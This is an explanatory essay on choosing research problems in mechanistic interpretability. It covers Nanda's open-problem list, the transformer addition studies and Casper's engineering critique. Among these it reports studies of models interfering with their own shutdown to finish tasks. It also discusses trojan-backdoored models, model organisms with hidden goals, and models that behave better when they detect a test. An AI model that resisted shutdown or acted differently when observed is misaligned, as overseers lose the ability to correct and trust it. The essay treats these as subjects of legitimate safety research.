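# What Independent Researchers Should Work On in Mechanistic Interpretability

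## Mechanistic interpretability and the researchers outside AI companies

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, using the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Engineers train such a model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting it slightly after each piece to improve its next prediction, rather than writing the rules it follows. They can read every number in the trained model without knowing what the numbers mean. The numbers fixed by training are the model's parameters. The numbers it computes while processing a particular input are its activations, and most of the techniques below work on those.

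Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is the field's most active recruiter and one of its best-known advisers to newcomers. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he used a question about sport to show what an experiment looks like.

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. The researcher asks the model "What sport does Michael Jordan play?" and records the activations, then asks the same question about Babe Ruth, to which the model answers baseball. The researcher then runs the Babe Ruth question again, but replaces the activations in one chunk of the model with those recorded from the Jordan question. If the answer changes to basketball, that chunk carries information that determines the sport. If the answer is still baseball, the chunk probably has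 little effect on it. Repeating this for each chunk gives a rough map of where the model stores the fact.

This is called activation patching. Neuroscientists cannot run this kind of controlled experiment, since no one can put a human brain back into exactly the same state and change a single thing. But patching between two prompts picks up only what differs between them. Nanda points out that a model does many things at once even on this simple question: it looks up the athlete, leans towards basketball because of the word "Jordan", leans towards popular sports in general, and keeps the answer in English. Whatever keeps the answer in English works the same way for Jordan and for Ruth, so the experiment doesn't detect it.

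### The basic techniques

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular task. For example, if someone could isolate the components that lead from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", they would be a circuit.

Researchers study toy models, which are very small networks or networks trained on artificial tasks, because they are easier to understand. Nanda studied one trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and worked out its method from its parameters. The network used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, which Nanda had not expected. Roughly, it turned each number into an angle and added the angles. Results like this encouraged hopes for ambitious reverse-engineering, which means explaining all or nearly all of a network's computation in terms people can understand.

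In language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, though researchers first hoped that each neuron, a single number in the list of activations, would stand for one thing. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises a common hypothesis that models hold more concepts than a layer has neurons, and so store the concepts along overlapping directions. The activations can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept is often a direction in that space, and it need not line up with any one neuron.

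A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect whether a concept is present. For example, researchers can collect activations from harmful and harmless requests and fit a linear regression to tell them apart. Running a probe takes almost no compute, so a company could keep it on whenever its model is in use.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change what the model does. One simple way to make one is to average the activations over a few dozen happy prompts and subtract the average over the same number of sad ones. Researchers then add the difference to the activations while the model writes.

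Both techniques require the researcher to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network trained to break a model's activations into many parts, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret the parts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out the arithmetic. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero. A decoder then uses those entries as weights on a dictionary of learned directions to build an approximation, $\hat{x}$. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

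$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term measures the approximation's error. The second counts the non-zero entries, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Researchers hope that searching for sparse directions will find meaningful ones, because they expect a real concept to matter a great deal in a few places and not at all elsewhere. Someone still has to read the passages that activate each direction and guess what it stands for.

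The guesses can be good. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, greatly amplified it, and briefly let the public use the modified model. When a user asked for a spaghetti recipe, the model included the bridge in the ingredients.

### Who works outside the companies

In this debate, an independent researcher is anyone who works on mechanistic interpretability outside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of the day. This includes students, academics, grant holders, participants in mentoring programmes and people teaching themselves in their spare time. Their resources range from a funded laboratory to a single laptop, so the same advice may not suit all of them.

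Researchers inside and outside the companies also collaborate, and some move between the two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), the field's main survey of unsolved questions, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and several nonprofits. Sparse autoencoders became popular through two papers that appeared at about the same time, one from Anthropic's interpretability team and one that Hoagy Cunningham and others wrote in a mentoring programme under Lee Sharkey's supervision. Cunningham has since worked on probes at Anthropic.

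Estimates of how many people work on mechanistic interpretability are informed guesses. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers around 2020 to hundreds by July 2025. Nanda estimated a couple of hundred. The total depends on whom one counts, because many academics do interpretability research with little contact with the safety community.

Most newcomers begin alone. Nanda advises them to read little at first, pick an interesting paper, reproduce its result and then try to extend it. The basics require fluency in linear algebra, some probability and reasonable coding skills, but no more advanced mathematics. Many start with the ARENA tutorials, a set of coding exercises by Callum McDougall that anyone can do at home. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is also a four-to-five-week course in London. *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants*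 advertised its ninth round for October and November 2026.

The ARENA course teaches skills but does not guarantee a position that uses them. When the January to February 2026 round ended, 24 participants were applying for full-time technical safety jobs or planning to, according to the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report*. After the next round, eight participants were applying for alignment roles and five intended to, according to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*.

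Mentoring programmes are the next step for many. In the largest, MATS, participants work full time for about three months under an established researcher, whom they usually meet once a week. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that the programme has had 446 fellows over four years, across all of AI safety, not just interpretability, and that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security. MATS selected these fellows because they looked promising, so we can't tell from this figure how many would have entered the field without the programme.

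Competition for places is stiff. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* describes how applicants were selected for the group that started in January 2026. Each spent about 12 hours on a research problem they chose and sent in a write-up. The best 32 or so went on to five paid weeks online, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight of them continued to the 12-week programme to write papers. Nanda, who had supervised around 50 people by mid-2025, says that complete newcomers who get that far often produce papers for leading conferences within three or four months. One such paper, led by Andy Arditi, found that a single direction governs whether a model refuses a request.

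MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gives another example, Joseph Bloom, who maintained TransformerLens, a widely used software library for interpretability experiments. Nanda mentored Bloom in the programme, and Bloom now heads the model transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute. LASR Labs is one of the smaller programmes that work in a similar way. It ran for 13 weeks in London from July 2026 with a stipend of £11,000, according to *LASR Labs Summer 2026 Applications Are Open*.

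Some people skip the programmes. A few funders give grants for retraining; in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had a scheme for people early in their careers. Other people join academic groups, such as David Bau's at Northeastern or Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's at Harvard. A doctorate takes years, but it gives students more freedom than almost any job to pursue unfashionable questions.

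### What they can and cannot reach in 2026

A beginner can work in Google's Colab, a free online notebook service with enough computing power to run a small open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anybody can download. That is enough for patching, probing and steering. Some useful projects do not use the model's activations at all. An outside group showed models interfering with their own shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, on Nanda's team, investigated by reading the models' written reasoning and rewording the prompts. The models stopped interfering once they were told that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that nothing about the project had required a big company.

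Researchers eventually outgrow free notebooks and rent processors by the hour. Programmes such as MATS help pay for this. MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for computing in summer 2026, and it offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for the round that starts in January 2027. Researchers can also use nnsight, a software library whose maintainers host some large models and let outsiders experiment on the models' internals. In 2025 these included a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, which is far too large to fit on one or two rented processors.

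AI coding assistants have helped as well. Nanda found his mid-2025 group of MATS participants notably more productive than earlier groups and suspected the assistants were the main reason, since they speed up beginners more than experts.

Training a full set of sparse autoencoders can cost far more than any student could pay. Anthropic's first paper on them examined a model with a single layer. In 2024 Nanda's team released Gemma Scope, more than 400 sparse autoencoders covering Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. Storing the activations from one location in one layer of the nine-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes, or roughly 14 kilobytes for each of the eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) they ran through it. The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Nanda recalled in the interview that it had used about as much computing power as training GPT-3, OpenAI's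 large model of 2020. Lieberum and colleagues give a lower figure, over 20% of that amount. They cite the expense as the reason research with these tools had stayed limited outside industry.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind again paid for the work and gave the results away. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the newer Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, around five times as much as before. The release includes transcoders, a related tool for tracing how one layer's activations produce the next layer's, and has versions fitted to the chat models as well as the raw ones. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, anyone can download the files, try a demonstration in a web browser or follow a tutorial in a free notebook. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, from May 2026, builds on the release.

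Outsiders can therefore use existing sparse autoencoders at almost no cost, but they can't afford to build a comparable set. A sparse autoencoder fits the model it was trained on, so each new family of models needs a new set, and outsiders have to wait for someone with a large budget to make one. According to the same announcement, Nanda's team has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

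The harder limit is access to the leading models. Outsiders can reword prompts to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini and compare the replies, but they cannot see the activations, which rules out patching, probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on those models. OpenAI also hid the full written reasoning of its o3 model from users. Companies have published interpretability results on their own closed models, but Lieberum and colleagues note that other researchers find this work hard to build on. For example, Anthropic has reported that probes on its frontier models can pick out requests for help with biological weapons. An academic can train the same kind of probe on an open-weight model but cannot check Anthropic's probes.

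How much this matters depends on whether findings from models that outsiders can inspect also hold for models they can't. Nanda expects that models of different sizes and designs will still tend to represent concepts as directions. He is less sure about details such as how a model represents deception, which might well differ between an ordinary language model and one trained to reason at length. A general finding about how models represent concepts is therefore a safer goal for an outsider than a detector for a company's closed model, at least until the company agrees to test it.

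These constraints leave a newcomer with many options, and people in the field disagree about how to choose among them. Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in 2022 and has since changed his mind about much of what makes a problem worth working on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why his team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Stephen Casper, an MIT computer scientist who co-wrote the *Open Problems* survey, argued in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* essays that the field had produced too little that engineers could use. A newcomer has to decide which problem to work on, what would show that the answer is useful, and whether to do this kind of research at all when other parts of AI safety are short of people.

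## Choosing a problem from Neel Nanda's list and his later advice

Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts, for people who wanted to start research but didn't know where to begin. He argued in December 2022 that the field was so young that many easy problems were still open. Beginners could get interesting results from small models or from models other people had trained. Most experiments ran quickly, so they would soon find out whether an idea worked.

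Each post explained why one category of problems mattered, gave some research tips and then set out the problems. There were nine categories.

| Category | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Toy language models | What does a single neuron do in a one-layer language model? |
| Circuits in real language models | How does GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, turn a person's name into an email address? |
| Algorithmic problems | How does a small network add five-digit numbers? |
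| Superposition (storing more concepts than there are neurons) | Does GPT-2 reserve some directions for a word's position in the text? |
| Training dynamics | Why does a network learning addition master each digit in a separate jump? |
| Techniques, tools and automation | When a researcher deletes an important component, which others take over its job? |
| Image models | Do later layers contain families of related neurons, as early layers do? |
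| Reinforcement learning | Why does a small trained agent cut down trees unsustainably fast in a new setting? |
| Learned features in language models | Which complex concepts do neurons in the middle layers respond to? |

Nanda graded the problems from A to D. Someone who had learned the basics could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, while a B problem would take several weeks at least. C problems were harder or vaguer and could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious ideas that the researcher would first have to turn into a plan. Nanda called the time estimates rough guesses. He also starred the problems he personally found most exciting.

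Nanda cautioned that his list favoured concrete problems on which newcomers could most easily make progress, and left out many that were less concrete but might matter more. A grade that marked a problem as suitable for beginners was therefore a poor guide to its importance. Nanda was less excited about the algorithmic problems than about some other categories, but recommended them as practice. He considered even a failed project a success if the beginner learned from it.

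### Five-digit addition

One of the starred B problems was to train a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add five-digit numbers, then work out how it does so. Nanda wondered whether it would use anything like the Fourier method his earlier network had used for modular addition.

Philip Quirke took up the puzzle at a 2023 hackathon. *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (Quirke, 2023) splits addition into small steps and proposes an order in which a network would learn them. Quirke ran no experiments, for lack of time and experience with the tools. The write-up takes the puzzle from Nanda's earlier research and doesn't mention the list, so the list may not have prompted the work.

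A few months later, Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on sums written as text, such as 54321+77779=132100. They generated new sums at every step and used about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so the model couldn't have memorised its answers. They worked in a Colab notebook, where each experiment took a few minutes.

Carrying is difficult for the model because it writes its answer from left to right. People adding on paper start with the units and carry to the left, but the model has to write the leading digit first. To find out how it handles carries, Quirke and Barez tracked its error on each digit during training. They also recorded which digits each of its three attention heads (the components that move information from one position in the text to another) read. Finally, they replaced each head's output with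 its average value, which removes what that head contributes to a particular sum, and checked which answers went wrong.

They found that the heads divide the work by column. To write a digit in the middle of the answer, one head adds the two digits in that column and ignores carries. Another checks whether the next column to the right adds up to at least 10, or to exactly 9. The remaining head checks whether the column after that adds up to at least 10. If $s_i$ is the sum of the two digits in column $i$, counting from the right, the model writes

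$$a_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

where $c_i = 1$ if $s_{i-1} \geq 10$, or if $s_{i-1} = 9$ and $s_{i-2} \geq 10$, and $c_i = 0$ otherwise. Fourier transforms play no part in it. When Quirke and Barez knocked out the head that adds the digits, the model's average error score on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Knocking out either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

A good answer to a problem like this should also predict the model's mistakes, as this one does. The rule uses only the two columns to the right. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units has to pass through the tens and the hundreds, which both add up to 9, before it can produce the leading 1 of 1000. The rule misses that carry, and the model did badly on such sums. A second model, trained from a different random start, had the same weakness. Quirke and Barez suggested that the rest of the layer had memorised how to combine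 the three heads' results, but they did not test this part of the explanation.

Quirke and Barez published the paper in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) then turned to sums with long carries. They trained 46 slightly deeper models, with extra examples of these sums, and 29 of the models made fewer than ten mistakes in a million. The accurate models that could add marked each column as carrying, not carrying or undecided, and resolved the undecided columns before producing the digits that depended on them.

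Quirke's progress supports Nanda's claim that beginners could do real research. It is less clear how far the result applies to larger models. Quirke and colleagues note that, in Anthropic's analysis, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining lookup tables with rough estimates of size, which differs from the method they found in their own models. Critics such as Casper doubt that toy tasks like this one teach engineers much.

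### How the list aged

Jay Bailey copied the problems into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people could sort them by difficulty, sign up for one and link to finished work. About 20 of the first 98 problems have such a link. These links are concentrated in the tidier categories. At least four of the seven beginner algorithmic problems have one, but none of the 23 problems on toy language models does. The spreadsheet only includes work that people reported, so the true numbers are probably higher.

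A link doesn't mean the work began with the list, as Quirke's case shows. Many of the linked pieces are small, such as a notebook on finding the largest number in a list, a network that sorts numbers with a single attention head, and a student's project on modular subtraction. A few are research papers. One continues an online post about how GPT-2 works out the next item in a sequence. That topic is close to one of Nanda's problems, but the spreadsheet describes the paper only as related work. The list certainly gave beginners exercises, but it is harder to establish whether it started much published research.

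In July 2024, Nanda added a note to the list saying it was out of date and he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He gave sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas, as an example of what it lacked. People kept using the list, and in April 2025 someone signed up for the five-digit addition problem, although its row in the spreadsheet already linked to Quirke's explanation from 18 months earlier.

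That same July, the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published more than 45 project ideas left over from its own planning. The team said Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field but no longer reflected what some researchers saw as its frontier. Much of the new list concerned sparse autoencoders and transcoders, including better training methods, public benchmarks, and tests of whether the directions they find hold up on other data. Other projects attempted complete explanations, such as writing ordinary code for every pattern that researchers could find inside a tiny story-writing model, then comparing the code's performance with the model's.

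### The 2025 guide

Nanda's next major piece of advice, a three-stage guide from September 2025, is mostly about how to learn research and secondarily about what to research.

The first is to learn the basics, for at most a month of full-time work. The newcomer codes a small transformer and learns the standard techniques, including patching and probes, well enough to write them from scratch. They only need to be able to use a sparse autoencoder that someone else has trained.

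The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about originality or importance at this point. If they have learned nothing after two hours, they should try another approach, and if two or three approaches fail, they can drop the problem.

The third stage is longer research, in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint the researcher should move on unless the project looks really promising. The choice of problem starts to matter at this stage, and Nanda suggests writing down at least 20 ideas before picking any. He also warns that beginners often become confident in a research direction before they have learned to recognise a bad one. They can avoid this by slightly extending an existing paper or by asking a mentor for a problem. To find a mentor, he told 80,000 Hours, newcomers should write to a paper's first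 author rather than the senior academic listed last, because junior researchers have more time.

Nanda's warning about fads applies to this third stage. He thinks a line of work becomes popular for a year or so, then runs into its limits, and researchers move on while newcomers are still reading the old papers. His most recent example was incremental work on sparse autoencoders, meaning small improvements to the design or projects done only to try the tool on something new. He had co-written some of these papers. He still recommended using sparse autoencoders to explore strange behaviour when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, and trying substantially different methods of breaking activations into parts.

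This warning came only 14 months after the note that listed sparse autoencoders as the main gap in the old list. A newcomer who responded to that note by making small improvements to sparse autoencoder design would soon have been working on a fad. Nanda's advice on how to work has changed much less than his choice of topics, so it is probably safer to follow.

He recommended three topics in particular.

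Model organisms are models that researchers have trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal. They are useful for building lie detectors, because nobody can tell whether a detector works without a model known to be lying. Some are free to download, and Nanda suggests experimenting with one as a first project.

Automated interpretability means having language models do some of the research. Early attempts showed only modest promise, but by 2025 AI agents could find the hidden goals in some model organisms.

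Nanda thought the field was neglecting reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most existing techniques examine the computation behind one token, but a reasoning model's answer depends on thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random. One newer method deletes a sentence from the reasoning, has the model continue from that point many times, and measures how often the answer changes.

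The guide also points readers to the survey by Sharkey and colleagues for other views. The survey covers weaknesses in the methods, ways to apply them to particular goals, and social and technical problems in the field. Nanda links to a newer list of open problems that he and others wrote while trying to avoid likely fads.

### Why Nanda gave up on complete reverse-engineering

None of the three topics requires explaining a whole model. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Nanda had described the core of the field as the question "Can we take a single model checkpoint and understand it", however much time and effort that took. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. He drew encouragement from Chris Olah's work on image models, which found neurons that detect curves, and from his own success with modular addition.

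By 2025 Nanda thought the project was basically doomed. He read the evidence as showing that models have some high-level structure that people can understand and that drives their important actions, along with a very long tail of minor rules of thumb that each matter only occasionally. Researchers can ignore the tail for many practical purposes, but to guarantee that a model isn't deceiving anyone, they would have to show that what they haven't explained is too small to contain the deception. He told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expected interpretability to provide that guarantee, and that he didn't expect any other method to either.

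The addition models show how hard it is to explain a model completely. Quirke and colleagues tested their explanation of one five-digit model by keeping the 48 components it included, out of 152, and replacing the rest with averages. The model kept 94% of its accuracy, while keeping 48 random components preserved none. Under a harsher version of the test, the model kept 62%. This is good evidence that they had found the main mechanism, but parts outside the explanation still affected accuracy, even though the model only does addition.

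AI agents might weaken Nanda's argument by cataloguing far more of the long tail than people could. But the hard part of a guarantee would still be showing that the catalogue is complete.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. In December 2025 he added links to his team's case for pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems by their value for safety and using the simplest method that works, with or without full understanding. He did not conclude that people should leave the field, but he advises newcomers who care mainly about safety to consider less crowded ones.

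### The shutdown study

The study of models that interfered with their own shutdown is a good example of this approach, and Nanda says outsiders could have done it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had reported the behaviour in models that were warned their machine might shut down before they finished a simple task. One possible explanation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) first examined what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while it worked. The model seemed to treat the task as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle to it. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of why a model acts, so the stronger evidence is that the model stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt gave shutdown priority over the task. A model that was protecting itself would have no obvious reason to stop resisting after that change.

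Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a series of increasingly firm prompts, the last of which told models that allowing the shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). How often models resisted depended on the model, the wording and where the instruction appeared. Palisade's researchers agree with Nanda that the models were mainly trying to finish the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. The remaining disagreement is about whether a clear instruction is enough to stop the resistance. A clear instruction was enough for the prompts and models the DeepMind team tried.

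In the five-digit addition project, Quirke knew the right answer to every sum and could inspect every number in the model, while the DeepMind team studying shutdown used only text and had no correct explanation to check theirs against. Their study ignored the model's activations, so it wasn't mechanistic interpretability on the usual definition. Nanda treats the use of activations and the rigour of the work as separate matters and cares about both. The shutdown study used simpler methods and dealt with a model that people use, on a question that matters for safety. A newcomer could reasonably start with addition to practise the techniques, or with a puzzle like the shutdown one to practise explaining behaviour.

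Outsiders do work on such questions. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which offers AI safety courses, set out to reproduce Palisade's experiment from start to finish.

### What AI agents change

Addition has also become a test of what AI agents can do. In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave two coding agents the same prompt, asking for the smallest transformer that could add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a blogger was unimpressed and guessed that a person could build one with 100 or fewer.

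By March 2026, Zarechnev had worked with an agent, Claude, to train an even smaller model (*MicroAdder*, 2026). It had 57 parameters and got all 10,010 test sums right. Quirke's later models had about 10 million parameters, although nobody had tried to make those as small as possible. The challenge also lets competitors change how the numbers are written, so some of the tiny models may face an easier version of the carrying problem. Zarechnev's released code, *57 Parameters Is All You Need*, includes an analysis of how the parameters carry out the addition, so the collaboration covered some interpretability as well as training.

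Agents can help with less tidy problems too. One of Nanda's MATS participants built a working agent in a day, based on GPT-5, that investigates how two models differ. Nanda's guide advises beginners to use language models to do most of their coding, check whether someone has already answered their question, and criticise their understanding of a technique. Since models tend to flatter the user, he suggests telling them that someone else wrote the explanation they are criticising.

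An agent can now do much of the work on the old list's beginner problems in an afternoon, so these problems are less valuable as research and less convincing as proof of skill. They are still good practice for someone who does the analysis by hand. Agents also make it easier to produce a result that looks right but is wrong. Incorrect conclusions and impressive-looking tests were already common enough in April 2026 that a newcomer complained about them in *The Field at a Glance* (2026). One person can now run many more experiments than Quirke could in 2023, but they still need to find a case like 445 + 555, where the explanation predicts surprising behavior, and check whether the model behaves that way.

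## Judging whether the work is useful

Casper argued for an engineering standard in February 2023, two months after Nanda's list. *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, originally 12 posts, opens by pointing out that almost every plan for making AI safe included interpretability tools, but engineers working on real problems hardly used them. By engineering-relevant work, Casper mostly meant things like fairly simple debugging, not spectacular results.

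Casper gave three reasons for this emphasis on applications in an AXRP interview with the host, Daniel Filan. The first was that powerful systems might arrive soon, in which case many people should already be working on applications. The second was that most interpretability research in AI safety was basic science, so the balance needed to shift. The third was that applications show researchers whether they are making progress. Filan asked whether a real science of deep learning might eventually be worth more. Casper had no argument against that in theory, but said people had been promising such a science since about 2017 without remarkable progress.

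### Four faults

Casper found four faults in a group of the field's best-known papers, though not every paper had all four.

The first was cherrypicking. Researchers studying image models had generated synthetic pictures that strongly activate a particular neuron, and the ones they published are often easy to describe. Casper looked at typical examples from a public collection and found them much harder to describe. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict how neurons would respond, and ordinary photographs that activate the neuron helped them more than the synthetic pictures did. A commenter replied that synthetic pictures can show which aspect of a photograph the neuron is responding to. Casper agreed that the two work well together, but still wanted tests on tasks instead of appeals to intuition.

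Researchers can cherrypick tasks as well as pictures. Casper asked the people who studied how a model chooses between "a" and "an" why they picked that task. If they had tried several simple tasks and reported only the one that worked, their result would look stronger than it was.

The second fault was a reliance on toy models and tasks. Casper's best example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. By their account, the circuit finds all the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any that appear more than once, and outputs the one left.

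Casper tried a passage in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone, whom the model must name. The names appear in the order Alice, Bob, Charlie, Charlie, Bob, so the rule of removing repeated names gives "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly says "Charlie". Quirke and Barez's rule failed on 445 + 555 just as their model did, but here the rule fails where the model succeeds, so the model must be using something the rule leaves out.

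The explanation may still be correct for the sentences Wang and colleagues studied. Casper praised their tests, in which deleting the circuit damaged performance, though the circuit didn't explain all of the ability. He also warned that part of a network can perform a task even if the whole network doesn't use that part to do it. Other researchers had shown that deleting unhelpful parameters was enough to make a network do a task.

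The third fault was that the work depended on a lot of expert effort. People could explain these circuits because the tasks were simple enough for them to guess the algorithm. But engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, so Casper expected this approach to fail where it was most needed.

Finally, the research had produced no competitive tools. Researchers using other methods had already greatly reduced a model's error rate in a high-stakes setting, found hundreds of ways to fool an image classifier, and removed the neurons responsible for a bias. Casper asked readers how impressed they would be if circuit researchers did the same.

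### What Casper wanted instead

Casper thought exploratory research should continue, since engineers do it all the time, but he objected to it taking up most of the field's effort. He thought researchers should be able to explain how such research might lead to something practical. When a reader defended the field by saying that understanding networks is valuable, Casper agreed it would be, but said most of the leading research didn't seem to provide understanding that would help with safety any time soon. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes a stronger case for theory, comparing AI researchers who see no need for it to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics.

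His most drastic recommendation was that the safety community should, for now, prioritise only the type of mechanistic interpretability that automates generating hypotheses about how a network works. One commenter thought full automation was too high a bar. The commenter argued that people's ideas are useful, so it would be enough if the human labour required grew very slowly as networks got larger. This seems the better target because it addresses Casper's worry about scale without ruling out methods that still involve people.

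Some researchers have since taken up the idea. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a plan with proposed experiments, describes a system that would state explicit hypotheses, test them, and let human experts step in. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* recommends training AI assistants to do the interpreting, provided that people can still use what the assistants produce.

Casper also urged safety researchers to learn from people outside their community. For example, safety researchers had written a great deal about superposition, while other machine learning researchers had already developed useful methods for a very similar problem they called "disentanglement". Casper admitted that the difference in vocabulary had confused him too.

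He wanted benchmarks most of all. A useful explanation should help someone predict how a model will handle new inputs, change its behaviour by editing it, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job.

### The trojan benchmark and the challenge

Casper helped build a benchmark around trojans, which are hidden flaws that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. As with a model organism, researchers already know the flaw, so they can check whether a tool finds it. Casper considered this good practice for finding a deceptive model, which might also behave well until it was in a situation its developers hadn't tested.

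The benchmark is demanding because nobody tells the user what to look for. Saliency methods, which are among the most common interpretability tools, highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output. They can reveal a trojan only if the input contains the trigger, and anyone who has such an input can see the model misbehave without them. Casper noted that these methods had tended to do badly when researchers tested them on practical tasks.

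His challenge to mechanists, also from February 2023, was closer to their usual work. He trained two small networks on data labelled by secret rules and asked people to recover the rules from the networks. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits, and the second, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Casper still considered these toy problems, but a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of a task that the researchers had not chosen themselves.

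Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn began work on both challenges at a hackathon and had solved them by the end of May. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that Casper considered the digit network fully solved and the transformer solved with some reservations. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, they explained how the transformer assigned its labels but did not recover Casper's rule. They argued that recovering it was infeasible because the network had never learned it. According to one entrant, the transformer was 97.5% accurate on examples it hadn't seen, so a network can score very well without having learned the rule its trainer intended.

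Casper chose the tasks, so the challenge partly addressed his complaint about cherrypicking, but not his complaint about scale, because two skilled people had again worked out small networks largely by hand.

### Whether Casper changed his mind

In May 2024 Casper estimated the probability that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve each of ten things. His probabilities added up to about 3.7, and by his count the paper achieved three. He called its experiments brilliant but saw no evidence that the method beat simpler ways of finding and removing harmful behaviour. He began to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability work was partly "safety washing", research that makes a company look responsible.

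A commenter thought this was too harsh because it mattered whether the method worked on large models at all. They also pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. It makes sense for them to do those comparisons and leave the scaling to others.

By October 2024 Casper was more hopeful. He ranked interpretability research in five tiers: speculation, a successful prediction, a toy or hand-picked demonstration, engineering that beats other methods, and a net benefit for safety. He put several recent results high in the third tier, including the discovery of the refusal direction. He thought one project had barely reached the fourth. In it, Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, and taught them to skilled players. Nanda had posted a forecasting question on whether sparse autoencoders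 or similar methods would beat the alternatives on a practical task within a year. Forecasters put the probability at 63%, which Casper considered too low.

In March 2025, Casper published his next post on the subject, "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". He had grown more optimistic about the results without lowering the standard. He also now worried that useful tools might help companies build more powerful models faster than they helped anyone make those models safe.

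### Proxy tasks

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed a method for keeping research useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety (a "North Star") and then an objective, measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal (a "proxy task").

For example, a researcher might want future models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. Those models don't exist yet, so as a proxy the researcher can take a current model that behaves better when it notices a test and try to remove that difference. The team checks a proxy by asking whether success on it would convince the researcher that they had made progress towards the goal. If it wouldn't, the researcher needs another proxy.

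The researcher then tries the simplest methods first, such as rewording prompts, reading the model's written reasoning, and using probes and steering vectors. They should develop a new technique only if these fail. The team admits that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are drawn to fancy techniques.

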